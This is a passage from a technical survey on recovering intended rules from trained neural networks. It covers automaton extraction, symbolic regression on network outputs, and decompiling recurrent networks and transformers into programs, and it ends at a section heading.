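van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched an automaton appear. Their task was streaming parity, in which the network has to output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Two states are enough. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on all strings of up to 10 symbols and extracted an automaton after each epoch, counting hidden states as one state only when they coincided.

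At first the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, so the network had memorized the answers. States began to merge at about the time the training error reached zero. Once the automaton became finite, the error fell suddenly for strings of all lengths at once, and the network was correct even on strings of 10,000 symbols. The final automaton had many redundant states, but minimization reduced it to the correct two.

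To explain the mergers, van Rossem and Saxe modelled two strings whose hidden states are close together. If training moves one of the states towards a place where the answer is right, continuity improves the answer for the other as well. For the squared distance D between the two states at the end of training, they derived

D = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B² is proportional to the sum of squared differences between the two strings' correct answers over the N continuations they share in the training data. A becomes negative when there is enough data and the initial weights are small enough. The states merge completely, with D = 0, only if A is negative and B is zero, so the training labels must agree on every shared continuation. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition.

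Van Rossem and Saxe trained on correct labels, but this formula suggests what a wrong one would do. B would no longer be zero, so the two states could not merge completely. When A is strongly negative, D is roughly B²/|A|. A single wrong label adds a fixed amount to B², while |A| grows roughly in proportion to N, so the two states would end up close together, and closer with more data. An automaton that distinguished every hidden state would keep the effect of the wrong label, but clustering would probably lose it by putting both states in one cluster.

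The mergers also depended on training conditions. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the network fitted its training strings but was no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. The boundary between this outcome and perfect generalization was sharp. On Grammar 5, which combines two parities, recovery also went from complete failure to complete success between two consecutive checks.

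### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton without needing the hidden states, using a teacher that answers membership queries and equivalence queries. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query presents a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

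For the rule against 000, the algorithm first learns that the empty string, 0 and 1 all belong to the language. Nothing separates them yet, so it proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample 000. The algorithm then adds the same ending to different beginnings of this string. Adding 0 to the string 0 gives 00, which is allowed, but adding 0 to 00 gives 000, which isn't, so 0 and 00 need separate states. The ending 00 separates the empty string from 0 in the same way. With a rejecting state for 000, the next automaton has the correct four states.

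Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher for L\*. Membership queries are easy because the network classifies any string, but equivalence queries are hard because nobody can compare a network and an automaton on all strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore kept a second, rough automaton, built by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with just one. When the two automata disagreed on a string, the researchers ran it through the network. If the L\* automaton disagreed with the network, the string became a counterexample. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the researchers split one.

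Each counterexample is thus a real disagreement with the network, and each state of the final automaton reflects something the network does. This helps describe f̂, but for recovering f*, no step removes the network's errors, because a string that the network gets wrong can serve as a counterexample like any other.

Weiss and colleagues trained networks on 54 random automata with 5 or 10 states and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. In 36 cases, the extraction ended with exactly the automaton that had labelled the training strings. This is a good result, but there was little to correct, because they had kept only networks that were right on all training strings and on at least 99.9% of further test strings. Most of the other extractions ran out of time, with automata that ranged from one state too few to 155 states, both for a 10-state target.

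A network trained on simple e-mail addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but extraction soon revealed errors. The network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, as well as "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". After 178 seconds, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and it produced no usable automaton within the 400-second limit. Clustering, with up to 100 clusters, returned an automaton that rejected every string.

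In another experiment, L\* found the intended automaton but later replaced it with one that was more faithful to the network. The strings had to contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them, and the network again had perfect training and test accuracy. After two counterexamples and 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed exactly the intended automaton. The search continued for another 85 seconds until it found that the network wrongly accepted "aca11". L\* then added states to account for such errors, and by the end of the 400 seconds the automaton had 118 states.

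Stopping earlier would have recovered f*. The long wait for the next counterexample was a clue, since the previous one had taken about eight seconds. But stopping early is unreliable. For a network trained on simple JSON lists, the early automata were close to the intended rule but never equal to it, and the last one had 441 states.

The sequence of automata can also suggest a rule that no finite automaton can express. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognize balanced parentheses, which is such a rule because nesting can be arbitrarily deep. L\* proposed automata that handled one level of nesting, then two, then three, up to eight. A person could guess the general rule from this sequence.

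### What L\* does with noise

Ye and colleagues used a later version of L\* in their noise experiments. They corrupted random automata with 20 to 60 states and alphabets of up to 20 letters, and the test strings averaged 99 letters. They replaced the equivalence query with random strings, about 1,200 in the first round and about 36,000 in the 250th, the last one allowed. Each string always got the same answer during a run, as it would from a trained network.

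The table shows the average information gain, which is the device's error divided by the learned automaton's error. The noise levels in each row are approximate because only flipping answers allowed exact control of the noise.

| Device's error rate | Flipped answers | Changed letters | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1% | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 0.25–0.4% | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.12–0.15% | 5.5 | 4.1 | 0.68 |
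| 0.08–0.1% | 15.8 | 39.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.025% | not tested | not tested | 0.71 |

With flipped answers, the gain rises from well below 1 to almost 16 as the noise falls from 1% to 0.1%. A rough count helps explain this steep rise. An automaton with 40 states and 12 letters has 480 transitions. Finding which of the 40 states a transition leads to takes at least five or six yes-or-no answers, so the algorithm relies on about 2,500 answers. About 25 of them are wrong at 1% noise, but only two or three at 0.1%. A wrong answer can send a transition to the wrong state, and the automaton may then misclassify every string that uses that transition, whereas the original device gets only the flipped string wrong.

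The crossing point is approximate, since other batches of random automata gave average gains of 0.40 and 2.6 at 0.25% noise. The gain also varied with string length. At 0.1% noise, it was about 9 to 11 for average lengths of 99 and 199 letters but only about 2 for averages of 9 and 999. Ye and colleagues suggest that very short strings do not distinguish the languages well enough and that very long ones lead to overfitting.

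The counter adds a fixed whole number for each letter, and the device wrongly accepts every string whose total ends at zero or below. Here the gain stays below 1 at every noise level, even when the device is wrong on only one string in 4,000. A finite automaton can keep a total only up to some bound, but in these experiments the total tended to rise with each letter, so strings that ended at or below zero had seldom climbed far above it. A moderate number of extra states can therefore reproduce many of the errors, and each counterexample from the device helps the algorithm build them. Random flips have no such pattern, so an extra state that fits one flipped string doesn't help predict the next.

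Ye and colleagues found support for this explanation in the experiments where the device altered some letters at random before classifying the string. This noise affects some automata less than others. An automaton that accepts all strings of odd length, for example, gives the same answers as before. Ye and colleagues defined a condition under which the corrupted language almost surely has no structure that a program could enumerate. Among automata with three letters, those that met the condition had an average gain of 11 at the lowest noise level, compared with 1.2 for those that didn't.

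They also tried to undo some of the overfitting. After the last round, they chose the smallest earlier automaton that nearly agreed with the final one. At 0.1% noise, this reduced the average size from 67 states to 45, close to the size of the originals, and left the gain about the same.

All these devices were corrupted automata, and Ye and colleagues left trained networks for future work. The networks that Weiss and colleagues studied seem closer to the counter than to random flips, since their errors included "aca11", "blw11", "drxr11" and others of the same shape. Clustering should handle occasional errors better than L\*, because it decides each transition by a majority over many visits, while L\* relies on a few single answers. Neither method can correct an error that the network makes consistently.

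### Newer architectures

Many early successes involved small second-order networks, in which each weight applies to the product of a hidden unit and an input symbol. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied clustering to five kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, which use gates to control what the hidden state keeps. For most of them, extraction got worse as the grammars became more complex. On the hardest grammars, where accepted and rejected strings are similar and almost equally common, several kinds of network failed. Second-order networks and one closely related design gave the most accurate and stable results.

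*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) also describes accurate extraction from gated networks as far more difficult. As in Kolen's concession, its own method trains recurrent networks only as a step towards building transducers, which are finite-state machines that output strings. MIPS, a system that turns networks into programs, also uses a finite-state machine as an intermediate step. Large alphabets are a separate obstacle, because L\* has to test every letter in every state. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents an algorithm that can extract automata even when the alphabet is infinite.

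Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, process all the symbols of a string together and have no hidden state that passes from one symbol to the next. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) deals with this by simulating the transformer as an automaton with continuous states and then running L\* on the simulation. The paper warns that the simulated transitions are not a true picture of how the transformer handles the language. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a transformer on modular subtraction, they found no clear mergers in its hidden layer but found some in its attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each position draws on the others. It is therefore doubtful that clustering would correct a transformer's errors as it does a recurrent network's. Dropping rare transitions works for recurrent networks because their errors happen in the step from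 one symbol to the next, which transformers don't have.

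## Extracting formulas from networks by symbolic regression

Automata suit rules about strings, but many intended rules relate numbers, such as the law that gives the force between two bodies from their masses and separation. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces a table of numerical inputs and outputs. To extract a rule from a network, the analyst uses the network's outputs in the table, so the formula describes f̂, including its errors, unless a simplicity prior or other information corrects them.

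### Searching for a formula

A symbolic regression program stores each formula as a tree. The tree for m/(r × r) has a division at the top, with m on one branch and a multiplication on the other. The multiplication has an r on each branch. The formula's complexity is its number of nodes, which is 5. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, so trying them all soon takes too long.

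Many programs evolve formulas instead. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe how the open-source program PySR does this:

1. Start with several separate populations of formulas.
2. Draw a few formulas from a population, usually two, and compare them on a mix of accuracy and simplicity. The better one usually wins.
3. Copy the winner and change the copy by altering, adding or removing a node, or by swapping branches with another formula. Fitter copies are more likely to stay.
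4. From time to time, simplify the formulas, adjust their constants and move some of them between populations.

The program keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity. These formulas form a trade-off curve, also called a Pareto front, along which the error falls as complexity rises. PySR then picks the formula with the highest score:

score = −Δlog(error) / Δcomplexity

Each formula's score is the drop in the logarithm of the error from the next simpler formula on the curve, divided by the number of added nodes.

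The table shows part of a curve that Tan and colleagues published. They trained a network on simulated particles with an inverse-square force between them. The formulas describe one number that the network computes for each pair of particles. m₂ is the mass of the particle that exerts the force, r is the distance, and Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations. The horizontal part of an inverse-square force is proportional to Δx/r³, because Δx/r gives its direction. The table omits constant factors and offsets, and the last column gives the scores calculated from the published errors.

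| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/(r(r + Δx)) | 0.0843 | 0.04 |
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The formula with complexity 18 has the highest score by a small margin, and its form is correct. The next formula adds 0.06 to the mass, which presumably fits a quirk of the network, but the error hardly falls and the score drops to 0.01. Choosing by score therefore filters out errors that take extra nodes to express and make up little of the total.

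The filter is weaker when the network is very accurate. Because of the logarithm, cutting the error from 0.0002 to 0.0001 earns as much as cutting it from 200 to 100. A compact term for a small systematic error can then score better than the intended rule alone. This may have happened when Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert temperatures, and count the 1s in six-digit strings. The correct formula was on the curve for every task except counting, but the score picked a longer one each time. For multiplication, it picked

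x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)

The first term is the intended rule. Tan and colleagues attribute the deviations to systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. An analyst trying to recover f* would have done better to look at the whole curve and choose the simplest formula with a small error.

### Fitting one part at a time

Symbolic regression becomes impractical when a rule has many inputs. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, consider a quantity that depends on 100 items through two unknown functions:

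z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀))

Suppose there are N candidates for f and N for g. The data contain only the items and z, so the analyst cannot test a candidate for g without also choosing one for f, and the search has to cover about N² pairs. The analyst can instead train a network with the same layout, in which one small network stands for g and another for f. Recording the inputs and outputs of each small network then allows the two to be fitted separately, which requires testing only 2N candidates. If N is a billion and the program tests a million formulas per second, testing the pairs would take about 32,000 years, and the separate fits would take about 33 minutes.

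Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, as they had in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019). For each pair of particles, an edge function takes the properties of both and returns a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a node function turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. The same structure appears in mechanics, where the forces on a particle add up and their sum divided by its mass is its acceleration.

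The messages do not have to be forces, however. When each message had 100 numbers, the true forces explained less than 4% of the variation in its main components. When Cranmer and colleagues limited each message to as many numbers as there were dimensions, the figure was at least 94%. This is because the accelerations caused by different neighbours add up. The node function must therefore turn a sum of messages into the sum of their separate effects, which makes it linear. If a message has as many numbers as a force has components, this linear function normally has an inverse, so each message is the true force after a linear transformation such as a rotation. With 100 numbers there is no inverse, and a message can include content that does not affect the node function's output.

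Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four force laws in two dimensions and fitted formulas to two message components for each law. The table gives the networks' average errors in predicting acceleration for two of the laws. The last column shows how many formulas the researchers marked as correct in form, although some of these have a small extra constant or include only one direction.

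| Limit on the messages | Error, inverse-square force | Error, springs | Correct formulas out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 numbers) | 24.07 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Two numbers | 25.25 | 0.16 | 8 |
| Penalty on large values | 21.67 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Penalty for departing from a normal distribution | 57.80 | 7.29 | 4 |
| Gradual removal of all but two numbers | 23.77 | 0.23 | 8 |

The network without a limit predicted about as well as the one in the last row but gave only half as many correct formulas, so a network's accuracy is a poor guide to whether an analyst can recover the law from its parts. Even the successful formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces lacked the mass of the particle that feels the force, because the edge function had learned accelerations instead of forces, which leads to the same predictions.

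### The dark-matter test

After finding a formula for each part, Cranmer and colleagues replaced the network's functions with these formulas and refitted the constants to the original data, so that errors from the separate fits would not accumulate. They then tried the method on a problem with no known law, using data on 215,854 halos (clumps of dark matter) from a simulation of the universe. The network used the properties of each halo and its neighbours to predict how much denser than average the matter at that halo was. The extracted formula adds up the neighbours' masses, with less weight for distant ones, and adjusts the total for the halo's own mass. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

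To test the formula out-of-distribution, they removed the densest 20% of halos and repeated the training and extraction. The new formula had the same form as the original. On the halos used for training, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the removed halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089. Treating these errors as distances gives an information gain of about 0.8 on the training halos and 1.6 on the removed ones.

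This gain depends on the original data as well as the network. Cranmer and colleagues took the form of the formula from the network but fitted its constants to the true densities of the training halos. Someone who had only the network would have to fit the constants to its outputs and could carry over some of its errors. The test does not show how well a formula fitted that way would predict.

### A network as a temporary stand-in

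Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, look for the formula behind a table of data and use a network only to discover the formula's structure. Suppose a function depends on two positions only through their difference. Then

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁ + a, x₂ + a)

for every shift a. The table rarely contains both of the points that this check needs, but a network trained on the table can estimate f anywhere. If the two sides agree to within 7 times the network's error on held-out data, the program replaces the two positions with their difference. It tests whether f is a product of two separate functions by checking the equation

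f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) · f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed values, with a tolerance of 10 times the network's error. These tests resemble the self-test for linearity, but the program tries many possible structures instead of assuming one.

Newton's law of gravitation shows how the steps fit together. The table lists the force and nine variables: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. The program first uses physical units to reduce these to six ratios. It then uses the network to find that two pairs of coordinates matter only through their differences, which leaves four variables, and that the mass ratio enters as a separate factor. The rest of the formula is 1 divided by a sum of squares, so its reciprocal is a polynomial, which the program finds by ordinary equation solving.

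The networks' errors were typically between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the size of the outputs, but the final formula can be exact. A network only has to be accurate enough to show whether a symmetry holds. When the program splits a function into two factors, it fits the first to the network's outputs with a loose tolerance, then divides the original data by that factor to get the second. For some searches it also minimizes a description length that gives extra weight to the formula's length, much like Zhu and Srebro's remedy for overfitting.

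AI Feynman found all 100 equations in a test set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while earlier public software found 71. On a harder set, it raised the success rate from 15% to 90%. A later version, *AI Feynman 2.0* by Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), keeps the full trade-off curve between accuracy and simplicity, and typically tolerates orders of magnitude more noise than the first version.

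If a real effect is smaller than the tolerance, the program can mistake it for network error and remove it. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) lists the difficulty of separating physical effects from noise among the current limits of automated symbolic regression. Another limit is that experts still have to prepare the data, especially by choosing the coordinates.

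### Newton's law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the graph-network method to NASA's orbital data for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained the network on 30 years of positions and accelerations for 31 bodies, recorded every 30 minutes. They did not give it the masses. Along with its weights, the network learned one number for each body, which divided the total force on that body.

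PySR then fitted formulas to 500 outputs of the edge function, and the best one was Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with this formula and went back to the original observations, as in the dark-matter test, to re-estimate the masses. The new estimates were very close to the true values, and the formula predicted the orbits far more accurately than the network had.

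The researchers supplied a good deal of physics. They designed the network so that acceleration equals force divided by mass and the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite. The second condition prevents the edge function from learning accelerations instead of forces, because the accelerations of two bodies with different masses are not equal and opposite. They also gave the network only relative positions and applied random rotations during training to encourage it to treat all directions alike. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

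### Lorenz equations and physics-informed networks

The Lorenz system is a set of three equations whose solutions follow a path with two lobes. It is chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. Tan and colleagues simulated one long trajectory, used a random linear map to convert its three coordinates into ten, and trained a network to predict their rates of change. Inside the network, a linear encoder reduced the ten numbers to three, a small network computed the rates of change of those three, and a decoder converted the result back to ten. The researchers then fitted formulas to the small network.

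On a later part of the same trajectory, the mean squared error was 8.2 with the network and 15.7 with the formulas in its place. But over 200 trajectories from random starting points, the formulas had much lower errors than the network. This is stronger evidence than the dark-matter test that extraction itself can remove error, because the formulas' constants came only from the network's outputs. Retraining the encoder with the formulas fixed reduced the error on the original trajectory from 15.7 to 12.7.

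The formulas still differ from the Lorenz equations. Part of the difference is harmless, because the encoder learned its own coordinates. But two of the three formulas contain products of three factors, such as x₁x₂². These terms are errors, because the Lorenz equations have no products of more than two factors and a linear change of coordinates cannot introduce them. Away from the training trajectory, the formulas were still more accurate than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to that trajectory and learned piecewise shortcuts.

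Another experiment used physics-informed networks, whose training loss also penalizes violations of a known equation. Each network had only ten data points. The table compares the true solutions with the extracted formulas.

| System | True solution | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave on a string | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
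| Damped oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The first two formulas are nearly exact. The third leaves out the shift of 0.10 and makes up for part of it with a lower frequency.

The researchers supplied most of the information needed to find these formulas. For the rod, the loss included the heat equation, the starting temperatures and the temperatures at both ends. These determine the solution except for one constant, the rate at which heat spreads, so the ten points only had to fix that constant. For the oscillator, the researchers supplied both constants in the equation, and the data only had to fix the starting position and speed. Both solutions can be derived on paper from this information. Extracting the formula still reduced a small error in the heat constant. The network estimated 0.196 and the formula implies 0.201, while the true value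 is 0.200.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

Unlike a graph network, a transformer has no part designed to compute forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of the next position accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then asked whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which a system's state (its masses, relative positions and relative velocities) determines all later motion.

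Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how the model learns new tasks:

1. Create many small data sets whose outputs depend only on the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each data set, which means training it further.
3. Compare the copies' answers on new inputs with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state.

If the model relies on the state, any one copy of it should give the same answer to inputs with the same state and often give different answers to inputs with different states. Across 100 data sets, the orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

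The probe also works for rules with finitely many states. Vafa and colleagues trained models on the moves of an agent along a line with five positions, and every model's top prediction was always a legal move. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, an LSTM scored 0.78 for treating equal states alike and 0.92 for telling different states apart, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. In the board game Othello, models fine-tuned to output the board often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the true one. The models seem to have merged states that they did not need to distinguish to predict legal moves.

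To look for a force law, the researchers fine-tuned the orbit model on 10,000 simulated solar systems to predict the size of the force on each planet. They then ran PySR on its outputs for five random samples of solar systems. In the formulas below, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun.

| Sample | Extracted law: force proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
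| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. PySR recovered Newton's law on every sample from an oracle trained on the true states, so the search method was not the cause. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. However, the formulas may exaggerate the differences. When no short formula fits well, symbolic regression returns whichever one fits the sample best, and that can change from sample to sample even if the model's behaviour does not. Either way, an analyst who gets a different law from each sample has good reason to reject them all, even without knowing the true one.

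### Two replies from 2026

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. The best linear readout of a position from the learned representations of the symbols had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. A model cannot compute an inverse-square force accurately without representing distances accurately.

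Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simulated orbits of a single planet and made three changes. They used continuous coordinates in place of symbols. They added noise to past positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with its own small errors. They also let the model see only the two most recent positions. Two are enough because, over a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

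where r is the position and a is the acceleration. The acceleration is the only unknown on the right, so the model has to compute it, and it is proportional to the force.

When the model was given two positions, a linear readout of the force from its activations had an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, that fell to about 0.9, but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse could be read from the activations with an R² of about 0.998. Models given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately. Ellipses correctly describe these orbits too, so accurate prediction alone does not favour Newton's law. Limiting the model to two positions favours it, but the researchers chose that limit because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. Finding the readout also required the true forces, and the researchers did not extract a formula.

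In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning destroyed what the orbit model had learned. They replicated the experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and fitted only a linear readout of the force. On 50 out-of-distribution test sets, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model and 0.45 for a linear readout from the raw inputs. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's representation of speed and distance. The fine-tuning data contained only one value for the star's mass, and Internò and colleagues think this let the model discard information it had previously used.

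The two replies are compatible. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83 at most, which is plausible for a model with an imprecise map of positions. Neither reply fully answers Vafa and colleagues, who asked what the model relies on when it learns a new task, because a readout can find information that the model does not use. But recovering f* may only require that the information is present.

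Symbolic regression on the readout gave F ≈ 1/r² + P(r, m₂), where P is a leftover term. The inverse-square part is right, but it lacks the two masses that multiply it in Newton's law.

Internò and colleagues also tested the method on simulated gases. In one simulation, the formula for internal energy was 1.48P, where P is the pressure, close to the true 1.5P. For a red supergiant star, it was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the density and v the radial velocity. They interpret the second term as a valid correction for kinetic energy and point out that it has the right units. But kinetic energy is not part of the internal energy they were trying to read out, so the term could also come from a systematic error in the model or the readout.

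In a third simulation, of a supernova, the original network predicted poorly. The readout from the unchanged network had a correlation of no more than about 0.2, and symbolic regression returned a formula with no physical meaning. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. Fine-tuning can therefore add a rule that the original network had not learned, as well as erase a learned one.

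## Reading programs from a network's weights and activations

In the graph-network experiments, researchers gave each part of a network a known job and then fitted a formula to that part. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes its answers when nobody has assigned jobs to its parts. They study its weights and its activations, which are the numbers that pass through it as it processes an input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, say that the field provides understandable algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a model's opaque details. Researchers look for inputs that make a neuron respond strongly, trace which neurons feed into which, and overwrite activations to see whether the answer changes. The resulting explanation describes f̂, including its errors, but it can still help recover the intended rule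 if the errors come from separate mechanisms that the analyst can recognize and leave out.

### From a recurrent network to a Python program

MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Opening the AI black box*, automatically turns a recurrent network into a Python program. The inputs and outputs are lists of bits or integers, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Train networks of increasing size until one answers all 65,536 test samples correctly, then search for a smaller one that still does.
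2. Simplify the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, since a network can, for example, rotate its hidden state and undo the rotation before the output. MIPS looks for a simple set and rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of an integer.
3. Record the hidden states, group those that nearly coincide, and label each group with integers or bits.
4. Rewrite the network as a finite-state machine, with one lookup table for the next state and another for the output.
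5. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables and put them into a Python loop.

Step 3 works because hidden states that store integers tend to lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched, tilted and shifted. Suppose a one-dimensional hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5k + 0.2, where k is the stored integer: 1, 2, 4 or 5.

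In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, the output and the carry. Given two input bits and the previous carry, the program outputs 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and it carries 1 if at least two are. This is the usual method of adding by columns. Michaud and colleagues also used verification software to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no set of test samples could show.

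Simplifying a network's weights can greatly change the program extracted from it. One program for summing the last five numbers contained constants such as 198 and 483. After MIPS simplified the weights, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them up.

MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy on 32 of 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, tested for comparison, solved 30 from examples alone, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues dropped any task on which training did not reach 100% accuracy, so every source network was already perfect on its test samples. The benchmark therefore shows that rounding can clean up imprecise hidden states, but not that MIPS can correct wrong answers.

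MIPS failed to recover the rule for the difference between two absolute values because noise in the hidden states put the wrong integer in a few entries of the lookup table. Michaud and colleagues note that a person could still see the rule in such a table, but MIPS needs a formula that fits every entry. The two-part code described earlier would suit this case, since it can list a few wrong entries as exceptions. MIPS also failed on other networks, such as those that found the most frequent number in a list, because they computed with continuous quantities and so had no lattice to find.

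The size of the search may also have been an obstacle. To interpret clusters as bits, MIPS tries every assignment of clusters to bit patterns. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. This may be why MIPS solved the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four.

### Decompiling transformers

Programs are harder to read from transformers because transformers often store several features in overlapping directions of the same vector. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the architecture. Its Discrete Transformer stores every intermediate result as a separate number. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small network inside the model combines only two numbers. Training starts with soft mixtures of the options for what to copy or combine and gradually narrows each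 mixture to one option. The researchers then test whether each head copies from a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and use PySR to fit formulas to the small networks.

One task was to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits, a and b, is 1. The extracted code computes

V = 3.57(a − 0.41)(b − 0.41) − 0.61

and then outputs −0.56V + 0.17a + 0.17b. Multiplying this out gives about 0.99(a + b) − 2.00ab + 0.01. Rounding the coefficients gives a + b − 2ab, which is exactly the intended rule. As in MIPS, the correction comes from a belief about the rule's form, in this case that its coefficients are whole numbers.

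The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks. On the other four, accuracy was 99%, 98%, 67% (binary division by 3) and 2% (motion in a magnetic field). The method also gave accurate formulas for five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle. But an analyst can't use it on a finished model, because the architecture has to be in place before training.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small, standard transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's by selecting positions, combining what is stored there, and transforming the result at each position. They first rewrite the whole network as a RASP program, with separate variables for each path that information can take through the layers. This translation is exact if the network's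 normalization steps can be replaced with linear ones, but the program can be enormous. They then remove every line that makes little difference to the output and, where possible, replace the remaining tables of weights with simple operations.

For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model gave a 56-line program and a four-layer model gave one with 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both to three lines, which count each character and pick the one with the highest count. For brackets nested at most four deep, the program matches the intended rule. It subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening brackets, then allows another opening bracket if the difference is less than four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero.

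Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They counted decompilation as successful if the program gave the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

| Kind of task | Did the model work on longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
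| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

The method mostly succeeded on models with few errors to correct, and it failed on every model that had not learned a rule that extends to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues argue that no short program exists inside those models. When they matched a program to the model only on the lengths used in training, they could decompile some of these models. They saw little value in such programs, which cannot explain why the model fails on longer inputs. But for recovering f*, it is sensible to ignore the model where it is probably wrong, provided the resulting program is right on longer inputs.

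Full decompilation has so far worked only for small models trained on one task each. For language models, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes a partial version that writes short programs to imitate individual attention heads. Replacing 30–40% of a model's heads with their best programs did not reduce its ability to answer questions. These programs describe which tokens a head attends to, which is still far from a rule for the whole model.

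### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

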